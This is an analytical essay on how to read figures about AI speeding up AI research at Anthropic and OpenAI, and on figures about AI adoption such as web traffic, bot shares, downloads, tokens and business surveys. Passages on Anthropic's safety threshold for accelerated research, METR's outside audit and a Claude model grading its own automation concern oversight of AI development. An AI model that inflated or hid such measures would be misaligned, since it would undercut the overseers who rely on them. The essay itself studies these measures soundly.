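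Anthropic's figures suggest that much of Claude's code is additional to what engineers would have written without it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% was 1.6 times the whole 2024 amount. Some of the extra work is valuable. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would probably not have had an engineer spend four years on those errors, so the fixes did not save it that much time.

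Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code output "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, tried to estimate the real gain from this figure in a personal post, though some colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, staff who spent half their time on that other work could at most double their output, however fast they coded. An eightfold rise is far above that limit, so engineers must be doing much less other work for each line of code, perhaps because many of the new lines matter less.

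### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built its index of automated research. The company collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. In August, Claude did none of the work entirely alone but led about 26% of it, and more than 90% of the work was at the level of "collaboration" or above.

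A threshold like this can make a small change look large. If a task counts as "led" once Claude does more than half of it, and Claude's share of every task grew from 45% to 55%, the index would jump from 0% to 100%. Because so much of the work was already at the level of collaboration, this effect may account for part of the rise from under 1% to 26%.

Claude's errors as a grader also matter. Ratings that are always too generous would cause a level bias, and a change of grader between February and August would cause drift. Anthropic has an interest in a high rating for Claude, and a model may misjudge what happened outside the written record, such as a lunch conversation in which two researchers settled the design of an experiment.

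A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. If cheap agents lead Anthropic to run thousands of extra checks, those checks enter the index's list of tasks as work that Claude leads, and the index rises even if people still do everything they did before.

Some forecasters have nevertheless extrapolated the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the choice of curve, and two readings aren't enough to determine which curve is right. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% in late November 2027. A logistic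 curve through the same two points, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027.

### OpenAI's success rates and spending

OpenAI published its methods in September 2026, in the first *Research acceleration* post. An AI classifier reviews records of researchers' sessions with agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier marks as uncertain, which could change the reported success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier marks 30 of every 100 tasks as uncertain and the agents succeeded at 46% of the other 70, or about 32. The success rate across all 100 tasks could then be anywhere from about 32% to 62%.

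The denominator also includes only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved coding for inference, the process of running a finished model. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of each, the combined success rate would be 52%. If they switched to 70% monitoring, it would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI did find that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so the doubling from 23% to 46% may understate how much the agents improved.

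The word "unaided" in the definition matters because, over the six months before the September post, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. Counting those tasks as successes would more than double the group's success rate.

Anthropic's experiments on research judgement show even more clearly how the choice of cases affects a result. The company asked Claude models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had sent a session in an unhelpful direction. A Claude judge, given the outcome of each session, preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, in 64% of cases. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

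Spending is easier to measure than success, but less closely related to what forecasters want to know. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The November median was four times as high, at $2,400, and Udinmwen puts the top users at up to $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, as much as a very good salary. But OpenAI values the usage at the prices it charges customers, which may be far above its cost of running the models. The total also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model, or when an agent fails and tries again. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

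Counts of agents' working time have similar problems. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked in the same month. The six-to-one ratio doesn't mean Anthropic gained the equivalent of six extra employees for each one it had. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

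### METR's trials with software developers

Laboratories can also ask their staff how much AI speeds up their work. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

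METR's evidence came from a randomised trial published in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24% and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The developers used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's, on large projects where their own knowledge gave them an unusual advantage. In newer data that METR (2026) reported in February 2026, developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although the margins of error were wide enough to include no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer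 wanted to work without AI, so some stayed away from the trial and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

In the first trial, developers thought that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI as without it, but they took 1.19 times as long, so the developers overestimated their relative speed by about half. Correcting for the same error would reduce the fourfold gain at Anthropic to about 2.7. Nobody knows whether the error carries over to different people with much better tools, but it is a reason to treat such polls as rough upper estimates. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and concluded that an earlier survey of the model's users provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

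### From faster staff to faster progress

Even an accurate measure of staff speed doesn't directly give the speed of AI progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments and training. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double in speed. Part of that progress comes from more computing power, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better methods, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on roughly ten, with great uncertainty, because ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This means each researcher does everything ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as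 many researchers.

Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or 40-fold if that gain was fourfold. Others disagree with this estimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a speed-up of about fivefold would be enough, and a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put it at around eightfold.

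The table shows the progress each view implies for a fourfold speed-up of staff, assuming that progress rises as S^a, where S is the labour speed-up, a = ln 2 / ln N, and N is the labour speed-up that doubles progress.

| View | N | Speed of progress if staff work 4 times as fast | If 2.7 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
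| Cotra | 10 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 40 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Correcting the poll for overconfidence lowers the result by at most 0.3, while the choice of N changes it by up to 0.5. A forecaster who starts from these polls should therefore spend at least as much effort on the conversion as on the poll.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

A company selling shares benefits if investors believe its product already does most of the company's programming, and Anthropic gave its figure of over 90% in a securities filing. Such figures also help with recruiting, since many researchers want to work where the tools are best. As with user counts, a company can choose the most impressive of several accurate figures.

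But a company may also want to look slower than it is, to avoid alarming the public and inviting regulation. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when AI progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered it plausible that it had exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was defensible, especially as Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated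 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Some companies also want industry-wide rules, and alarming figures may help them get these. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its September data at the same time as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. Because laboratories have motives both to overstate and to understate their use of AI, forecasters can't simply adjust all their figures downward.

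### What an outside auditor can verify

The best argument for using these figures is that outsiders have little other evidence. Laboratories use models internally before releasing them, so public products give a delayed picture. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's internal models to the public ones raised an estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside analyst, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more in September. Anthropic's figure was closer to what METR later found.

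METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees, studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

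METR's public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Because the index tracks how good the models are, forecasters don't need to convert code or spending into progress. But it can't show how much of the acceleration is due to AI, and METR's reasons for its 80% figure are not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

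Auditors could check most of the laboratories' regular figures with fairly little work. They could trace a random sample of code changes to their authors, and compare OpenAI's usage records with its spending figures. They could also have people re-rate some of Anthropic's 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. From a random sample of 400 tasks, they could estimate a share of 26% to within about four percentage points, which is precise enough to detect whether Claude's ratings are much too generous. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data to monitor such measures.

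An auditor can't tell from records alone how fast the staff would have worked without AI. To find out, the laboratory would have to withhold its best model from randomly chosen tasks and let the auditor compare the results. METR's second trial shows how difficult this would be, since developers who relied on AI avoided submitting the tasks where it helped them most. A laboratory could require its employees to take part, but the trial would slow its research.

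## Web traffic, downloads and token counts, and how bots distort them

Outsiders can estimate how much an AI company's products are used from indirect measures such as website visits, software downloads, activity on Windows computers and tokens passing through intermediaries. Many of these figures come out monthly or quarterly and cover several companies in the same way. But they all count events on machines, and software now generates many of those events by itself.

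### How trackers estimate visits

Similarweb, a well-known tracker of web traffic, estimates how many people open ChatGPT rather than counting them directly. It records the browsing of a panel, a sample of people whose devices report which sites they visit. It adds data from partners and from websites that share their own visitor counts, then uses statistical models to estimate the traffic of all other sites. In the simplest version of this calculation, each panel member represents many similar people. If the panel has 1,000 members in a country with 10 million internet users, each member represents 10,000 people, so 300 visits by the panel become an estimated 3 million.

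If panel members use AI twice as much as similar people outside the panel, the estimate will be twice the true figure. This bias affects estimated levels of use but has little effect on growth rates while the panel stays the same. Random error matters more for small countries and little-used products. The relative error is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of users in the panel, so it is about 2% for a chatbot with 2,500 users in the panel and 20% for one with 25.

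Web traffic also leaves out use that happens away from the website. Between November 2024 and November 2025, ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5 times, according to Epoch AI, while its weekly users roughly tripled. Epoch AI suggests that use moved to the mobile app, which Similarweb's web figures don't cover. People downloaded the app 1.9 billion times in the year to September 2025.

The size of the move required depends on how many users were on the web at the start. Assuming web users kept visiting as often as before, if 80% of users started on the web, then 40% were on it a year later and the number using only the app grew ninefold. If half started on the web, the number using only the app grew 4.5-fold. Either increase is possible for the most downloaded app of the year. The gap would also widen if new users visited less often or if the user count were inflated, but the US poll described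 earlier makes a large overcount unlikely.

Web traffic can badly understate growth when people switch to apps. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that ChatGPT's web traffic had been flat since September. A forecaster who relied on it would have expected the number of users to stall, but OpenAI announced 900 million weekly users the following February.

The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses Similarweb data to estimate the number of users instead of visits. It takes the monthly unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites, removes duplicates across the sites, and divides by each country's population. The average share across member countries of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026.

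The researchers left out other chatbots because they found that people who use them almost always visit one of the three main sites too. This may be true of people who use chatbot websites, but it isn't true of people who use only Meta AI inside WhatsApp. The measure also excludes AI built into other software, and programs that call a model directly. These omissions make it understate the level of AI use, and also the growth if the omitted uses are growing faster than the chatbot websites.

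### Microsoft's AI User Share

Microsoft has a much larger sample than any panel, because Windows computers send it usage data automatically (telemetry) unless the owner opts out. It uses this data to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) put the worldwide share at 15% in mid-2025.

The telemetry shows which Windows users visit AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Microsoft then scales this up to the whole population, as in this invented country:

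| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Share of Windows users who visit AI sites | 50% |
| Multiply by a factor for access to a PC or tablet, here 0.4 | 20% use AI on a computer |
| Multiply by the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, here 1 | 20% use AI on a phone |
| Add the two and subtract the assumed overlap (20% × 20% = 4%) | 36% use AI |

Each step involves a judgement. Misra and colleagues count only people with at least 90 minutes of recorded use a month, because occasional users would lower the share. Where unusually few people in a country send telemetry, they mix the local result with the global average, in equal parts if the opt-in rate is half the average. This mixing lowers estimates for high-use countries, particularly in parts of Europe, where many people opt out.

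For the computer-access factor, Misra and colleagues estimate the number of devices per working-age person, not the share of people who have a computer. They then rescale the results so that the country with the fewest per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. A country's score therefore depends partly on how many devices other countries have.

The result in the example depends most on how many people use AI on both a phone and a computer. Misra and colleagues assume that using AI on one is statistically independent of using it on the other. They acknowledge that the true overlap is probably larger, which could make the result slightly too high. But if everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the total would be 20%, not 36%.

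Both the quality of the data and the size of these adjustments vary by country. Microsoft's chief data scientist, Juan Lavista Ferres, therefore went too far when he said on the podcast Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith that the adjustments allow an "apples-to-apples comparison" between countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that the figures for some countries are regional averages. The measure also leaves out AI features inside other software.

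Microsoft's estimate of the level of AI use is probably too low, even with the generous assumption about overlap. It put US use at 28.3% for the second half of 2025. In Epoch AI's November poll, 59.8% of men and 54.4% of women had used at least one AI tool in the past week. The poll may overstate use, but OpenAI's own count also implied a higher figure than Microsoft's, with at least 33% of Americans online using ChatGPT every week.

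The global figure looks low too. Microsoft's latest estimate, for the second quarter of 2026, is 18.8% of working-age people, or about 1 billion if there are some 5.3 billion of them worldwide. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT alone had 1.1 billion monthly users in May.

Microsoft's series also mixes half-year and quarterly figures, so its growth needs careful reading. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (Microsoft, 2026) puts the worldwide share at 15.1% in the first half of 2025, 16.3% in the second half and 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft describes the 1.5-percentage-point rise to 17.8% as one quarter's growth. The share rose only 1 point the following quarter, which looks like a slowdown.

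But the 16.3% covers half a year. If it is an average of those six months, its midpoint is the end of September 2025, four and a half months before the midpoint of the first quarter of 2026. In that case, the share rose by 0.33 points a month between those midpoints and at the same rate in the following quarter, so growth did not slow.

News reports added errors of their own. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives the second-quarter increase as 1%. The Thai news agency สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์ (2026) correctly gives it as one percentage point, a relative increase of 5.6%. If repeated every quarter, these rates would produce annual growth of 4% and 24% respectively. The headline of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* is misleading, because the US share rose from 31.3% to 33% even though the country stayed in 21st place.

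The OECD and Microsoft disagree about how fast AI use grew in Singapore. The OECD's rate rose from 36% to 63% during 2025, while Microsoft's rose only from 58.6% in mid-2025 to 63.4% in early 2026. The final figures are similar partly by coincidence, because the OECD divides by the whole population and Microsoft by the working-age population. If three-quarters of Singaporeans are of working age and nearly all the website visitors are among them, the OECD's 63% would be about 84% on Microsoft's definition.

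Microsoft's method could miss growth on phones, because it starts from computer use and assumes a stable relationship between computer and phone use. Similarweb's panel could have changed during the year, and its errors are larger in small countries. A forecaster with only these two sources should treat Singapore's growth rate as unknown.

Rankings also depend on what is counted. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compared each country's share of Claude conversations with its share of the world's working-age population. Israel ranked first, with seven times the use expected from its working-age population. Microsoft, which counts users of many AI products, ranked Israel 12th in the second half of 2025.

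### How websites detect bots

Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any non-human internet traffic. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, so it sees an unusually large part of the web. Some bots are easy to recognise because they identify themselves. Belson explains in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* that Cloudflare verifies these bots by a cryptographic signature or by checking that they come from their operator's internet addresses.

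Detection software has to infer from clues whether other visitors are bots. Requests are probably automated if they come from a data centre, arrive faster than a person could click or lack the technical details that a real browser sends. But bots can imitate browsers. According to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), 78.6% of bot requests in Cloudflare's data gave Chrome as the browser, compared with 68.3% of human requests. Detection software can also mistake people for bots, for example when their privacy software hides details that a browser would normally send.

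Even specialists disagree about which company a bot belongs to. Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed 3 to 6 million unrelated requests a day to it, and that its own traffic came from users' questions, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. An AI agent that operates a customer's own browser is even harder to classify, because the software makes the visit at a person's request.

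Better detection can look like growth in bots. Suppose bots make 35% of requests and detection software wrongly flags 3% of human requests. If the software goes from catching 80% of bots to catching 95%, the measured bot share will rise from about 30% to about 35%. TechnologyChecker reports almost the same rise in Cloudflare's measured share, from 30.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 35.5% a year later. Better detection could have caused that rise, but the similarity doesn't show that it did.

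Cloudflare's data contain sudden changes that look like changes in how it classifies traffic. On 24 September 2026 the bot share jumped by about two percentage points worldwide, and it rose on the same day in the US, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker thinks a change in classification is more likely than a simultaneous change in behaviour. Anthropic's share of verified bot traffic also rose from under 2.6% in May to 12.7% in June, perhaps because Cloudflare had begun to verify one of Anthropic's agents. A forecaster should check for such jumps before fitting a growth rate.

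### Are most web visitors bots?

In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that bots had overtaken people online for the first time. YugaTech's *Bots Now Outpace Humans Online, Cloudflare CEO Says* (2026) reports the split as 57.5% bots and 42.5% people. Three months later, the technology company 51Degrees put AI bots at 13% of web sessions. Both figures could be right, because they cover different bots and different events.

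Prince's figure covers all kinds of bots, but only requests for HTML, the text files that make up web pages. VPN Central points out in *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* that the figure leaves out most other online activity, such as streaming and mobile apps. It also covers only seven days, according to Coinlive.

When Cloudflare counts requests for every kind of content, bots made up only 34.8% in June. A person's browser usually fetches a page's images and scripts as well as its text, while many crawlers take only the text. The two Cloudflare figures fit together if people generate about 2.5 times as many requests in total for each HTML request as bots do:

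57.5 / (57.5 + 42.5 × 2.5) ≈ 35%

The figure from 51Degrees counts only 72 named AI-related bots. Brooker (2026) reports in *Amazon and Meta AI bots account for most website visits* that the company analysed three billion visits to its clients' sites in the year to May 2026. It counted sessions, so a bot that fetches 500 pages in one visit counts once, whereas Cloudflare would count at least 500 requests. Benjamin (2026) adds in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* that 51Degrees left out Google's main crawler, which collects pages for both search and AI, and may have mistaken some disguised crawlers for people.

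| Source | Bot share | What it counts | Which bots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | 57.5% | Requests for HTML | All |
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | 34.8% | Requests for all content | All |
| Fastly, cited by Benjamin | 49% | Web traffic | All |
| 51Degrees, May 2026 | 13% | Sessions on clients' sites | 72 named AI-related bots |

"AI-related" is a broad category. Over the year, Amazon's bot accounted for 4.1% of all sessions and Meta's for 2.9%, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's bots together accounted for under 0.3%. The list also includes AhrefsBot, which serves a marketing tool and a search engine. In Brooker's headline, Amazon and Meta account for "most website visits", but their bots made only about 7% of all visits, which was a majority of the visits made by the 72 bots.

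The reported growth is misleading too. Both articles say that AI bot traffic rose by 62.5%, but this is the increase in its share of sessions, from 8% to 13%. If all other traffic stayed the same, the number of AI bot sessions rose by about 72%.

Cloudflare's earlier data contradict Prince's "first time" claim. According to Belson, people made about 43% of HTML requests at the start of 2025 and 47% on 2 December, so bots already made the majority on both dates. In early June 2025, the share from bots other than AI crawlers and Google's crawler was 25 percentage points higher than the share from people, so people made no more than about a third of the requests. If Cloudflare classified requests the same way in both years, the bot share of HTML requests fell in the year before Prince's announcement.

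The change of measure also exaggerates growth. In 2025 Cloudflare put bots at around 30% of global web traffic, as quoted in FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025). Comparing that with the 57.5% makes the bot share seem to have almost doubled in a year.

Anyone writing a forecasting question about when bots will outnumber people therefore needs to name the exact series. Fortune (2026) reports that in March Prince expected bots to pass 50% only at the end of 2027. On the HTML series, they had already passed 50% before he made that prediction. On the series for all content, the bot share rose by 5.4 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 50% around spring 2029.

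Prince attributed the change to AI agents, but the evidence for this is weak. According to TechnologyChecker, fetches made in response to a user's question accounted for only 3.7% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026, while crawling to train models accounted for 47.6%. HUMAN Security, cited by Fortune, found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold, but agents could have grown that much from a very small base and still be a small part of traffic. The 3.7% could be too low, however, because Cloudflare's category may miss agents that use ordinary browsers.

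Many of the firms that publish bot figures, including Cloudflare and HUMAN Security, sell protection against bots. 51Degrees sells a product that charges AI bots for collecting content. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* calls Prince's claim a sales pitch. The evidence doesn't support the word "lying", since the 57.5% was a real reading and Cloudflare publishes the lower figure on the same dashboard. But Cloudflare profits from worry about bots, and it chose the more alarming of the two numbers. Some critics also have products to sell. The website that published Botcrawl's *Cloudflare Says Bots Are 57% of Web Traffic but They Are Wrong* offers its own bot monitoring.

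None of these percentages measures how many people use AI. Traffic from crawlers that collect training data reflects the activity of AI companies, not that of their customers. Crawlers distort Similarweb's estimates less than they distort a website's own visitor count, because its panel records activity on real people's devices.

### Fake activity, repeated downloads and working agents

Automated activity affects adoption figures differently depending on its purpose. The table shows the likely errors from treating the count as a number of users.

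| Activity | Example | Effect on level | Effect on growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faked to inflate a measure | Bought stars on GitHub | Too high | Too high while faking spreads, too low after a purge |
| Innocent, but not a new user | A build system that downloads the same package again | Too high | Too high when automation grows faster than the number of users |
| Done by an agent for a person | An agent that searches 20 websites | Too high as a count of users, but real use | Usually much too high |

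Users of GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, can star projects, and investors and developers often treat stars as a sign of popularity. But people also sell fake stars. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, a peer-reviewed study, Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did almost nothing except give a star, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time.

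A study of GitHub found about six million suspected fake stars, with a surge in 2024. Most promoted short-lived projects that spread malware, but AI projects were among the main types in the rest. The fake stars helped to attract real ones for less than two months and were a liability after that. The study's method can't prove that any particular star was fake, and it would miss sellers whose accounts behave more like real people. A forecaster who uses stars to track interest in AI software should therefore expect some false growth in 2024, and sudden falls whenever GitHub deletes the accounts that gave fake stars.

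The number of accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a poor measure of how many people use it. The security firm Wiz found a database the site had left exposed, which listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per person. Anyone could register huge numbers of agents with a short program, and people could also post while posing as agents. Some owners may have run several useful agents, so the 1.5 million probably includes both fake activity and real use.

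Automated systems can inflate download counts even when nobody intends to deceive. Programmers often use build systems, which assemble and test a program after each change. These systems may download every package the program needs from scratch each time. If a team of ten makes 100 changes a day, its build system can download the same AI package 3,000 times a month. npm, the main library of JavaScript packages, counts these downloads, as well as downloads by sites that copy the whole library.

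AI itself makes this distortion worse. Developers uploaded code changes to GitHub 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year earlier, according to Microsoft's first-quarter report. If many of those uploads triggered new builds, package downloads will have risen steeply even without more programmers using the packages.

Automated requests can also inflate model download counts. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counts requests for certain files in each model's folder. It includes requests that only check whether a file has changed, so a program that already has the model can add a "download" each time it starts. A model used in a popular automated test may therefore seem more widely used than one that thousands of people downloaded once and kept.

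Forecasters can remove part of this error by excluding downloads made by build systems. PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, publishes download records that show which program made each request and often whether it ran in a build system. The filtered count is lower and closer to the number of people, although the records don't identify every build system. It can still count one person many times, so it is better for measuring growth than for estimating the number of users.

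Agents that work for people are harder to correct for, because removing them from the counts would also remove real use. The number of GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program) associated with AI agents rose 28-fold, from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Over about the same time, Microsoft's estimate of the share of people using AI rose by less than a fifth. The pull requests are good evidence that programmers are giving agents far more work, but they don't measure how many programmers use agents.

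When a user asks ChatGPT a question that needs current information, a bot called ChatGPT-User may fetch web pages to answer it. Belson reports that the bot's traffic peaked in 2025 at as much as 16 times its level at the start of the year. The traffic followed a weekly rhythm and dipped between June and August, when many students and workers were on holiday, so people were clearly prompting the fetches. But the number of ChatGPT users only about doubled that year, so most of the growth came from more fetches per user.

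No fixed rate converts an agent's requests into a number of people. In IBM's *The web’s top user?*, the engineer Sandi Besen says a single question to a research agent may set off about 20 searches. In TechCrunch's *Online bot traffic will exceed human traffic by 2027, Cloudflare CEO says*, Cloudflare's CEO, Matthew Prince, says a person shopping for a camera might visit five sites, while an agent will often visit 1,000 times as many. Neither figure comes from a published measurement, and they are too far apart to support any estimate of the number of users.

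Appel and colleagues found that businesses handed over whole tasks in 77% of their use of Anthropic's API, which lets other programs call its models, compared with about half of conversations in the Claude app. A company's program can make a million requests without any employee opening a chatbot.

### What token counts measure

Token counts are closer to the amount of work that models do than visits or downloads are. The total is a product of several quantities:

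tokens = users × requests per user × tokens per request

If the total number of tokens grows 24-fold, the number of users may have grown only 1.5-fold, with twice as many requests per user and eight times as many tokens per request. A forecaster who knows only the total can't tell how much each of these grew.

Tokens per request have risen partly because newer models reason in writing before they answer. A model that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer produces 11 times as many tokens as one that gives the same answer directly. In late 2025, it was unclear how much this affected the average chatbot user. Epoch AI found that only a small fraction of users regularly used the reasoning functions, but it also didn't know how much of ChatGPT's token use came from a few very heavy users.

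Agents also increase token counts because they usually resend the model everything that has happened so far at each step. If each step adds c tokens, the model will have processed c × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens after n steps. With 1,000 new tokens per step, a 50-step task uses about 1.3 million input tokens and a 100-step task about 5 million, almost four times as many. Suppliers often store the repeated text and charge less for it, but they may still include it in their totals.

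Companies also add AI features that users didn't request. When a search engine puts an AI summary above its results, every search that triggers one uses tokens, even if the person scrolls past it. In May 2025, Google said it was processing more than 480 trillion tokens a month across its products, about 50 times as many as a year earlier. The number of people using Google's AI can't have grown 50-fold, because it would have had to rise from almost nothing to hundreds of millions in a year. Token counts can also understate growth in use, because a better model may finish the same work with fewer tokens.

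Token totals are still useful for forecasting demand for computing power, since longer reasoning and summaries that nobody reads both use chips. But a token from a small model takes much less computing power than one from a large model, so a company that moves simple tasks to smaller models can use more tokens while needing fewer chips.

The most widely quoted public shares of token use come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. Its customers are mostly programmers and small firms that want to compare models or switch between them. Large companies often buy directly from a model's developer or through a cloud provider, and use of the ChatGPT and Gemini apps doesn't go through OpenRouter. Its shares therefore probably understate companies with popular apps and large direct contracts, and overstate models that are new, cheap or temporarily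 free. In September 2025, for example, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 led OpenRouter's rankings while several programming tools were offering it for free.

OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors, analysed about 100 trillion tokens of this traffic in *State of AI* (2025). The average request had grown from about 1,500 input tokens to more than 6,000 in under two years, so token use would have quadrupled even if the number of requests had stayed the same. Programming had grown from 11% of tokens to more than half during 2025, so the shares are a better guide to what programmers choose than to AI use in general. The sample was also small compared with the whole market, since Google had reported processing almost five times as many tokens in a single month.

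## Surveys of businesses

Surveys can estimate how many firms use AI, which web traffic and token counts can't. The estimate depends on which firms get the questionnaire, how it defines use and who fills it in. Goldschlag shows in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9% to 78%. The lowest came from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) and the highest from a survey of executives.

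### How the BTOS works

The Census Bureau selects about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees and splits them into six panels of about 200,000. It sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks, so each business receives it every 12 weeks for a year, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025). After a year, it draws a new sample. The 24 questions are mostly on topics such as sales, staff and prices, but they always include one on whether the business used AI in the last two weeks and another on whether it expects to use AI in the next six months.

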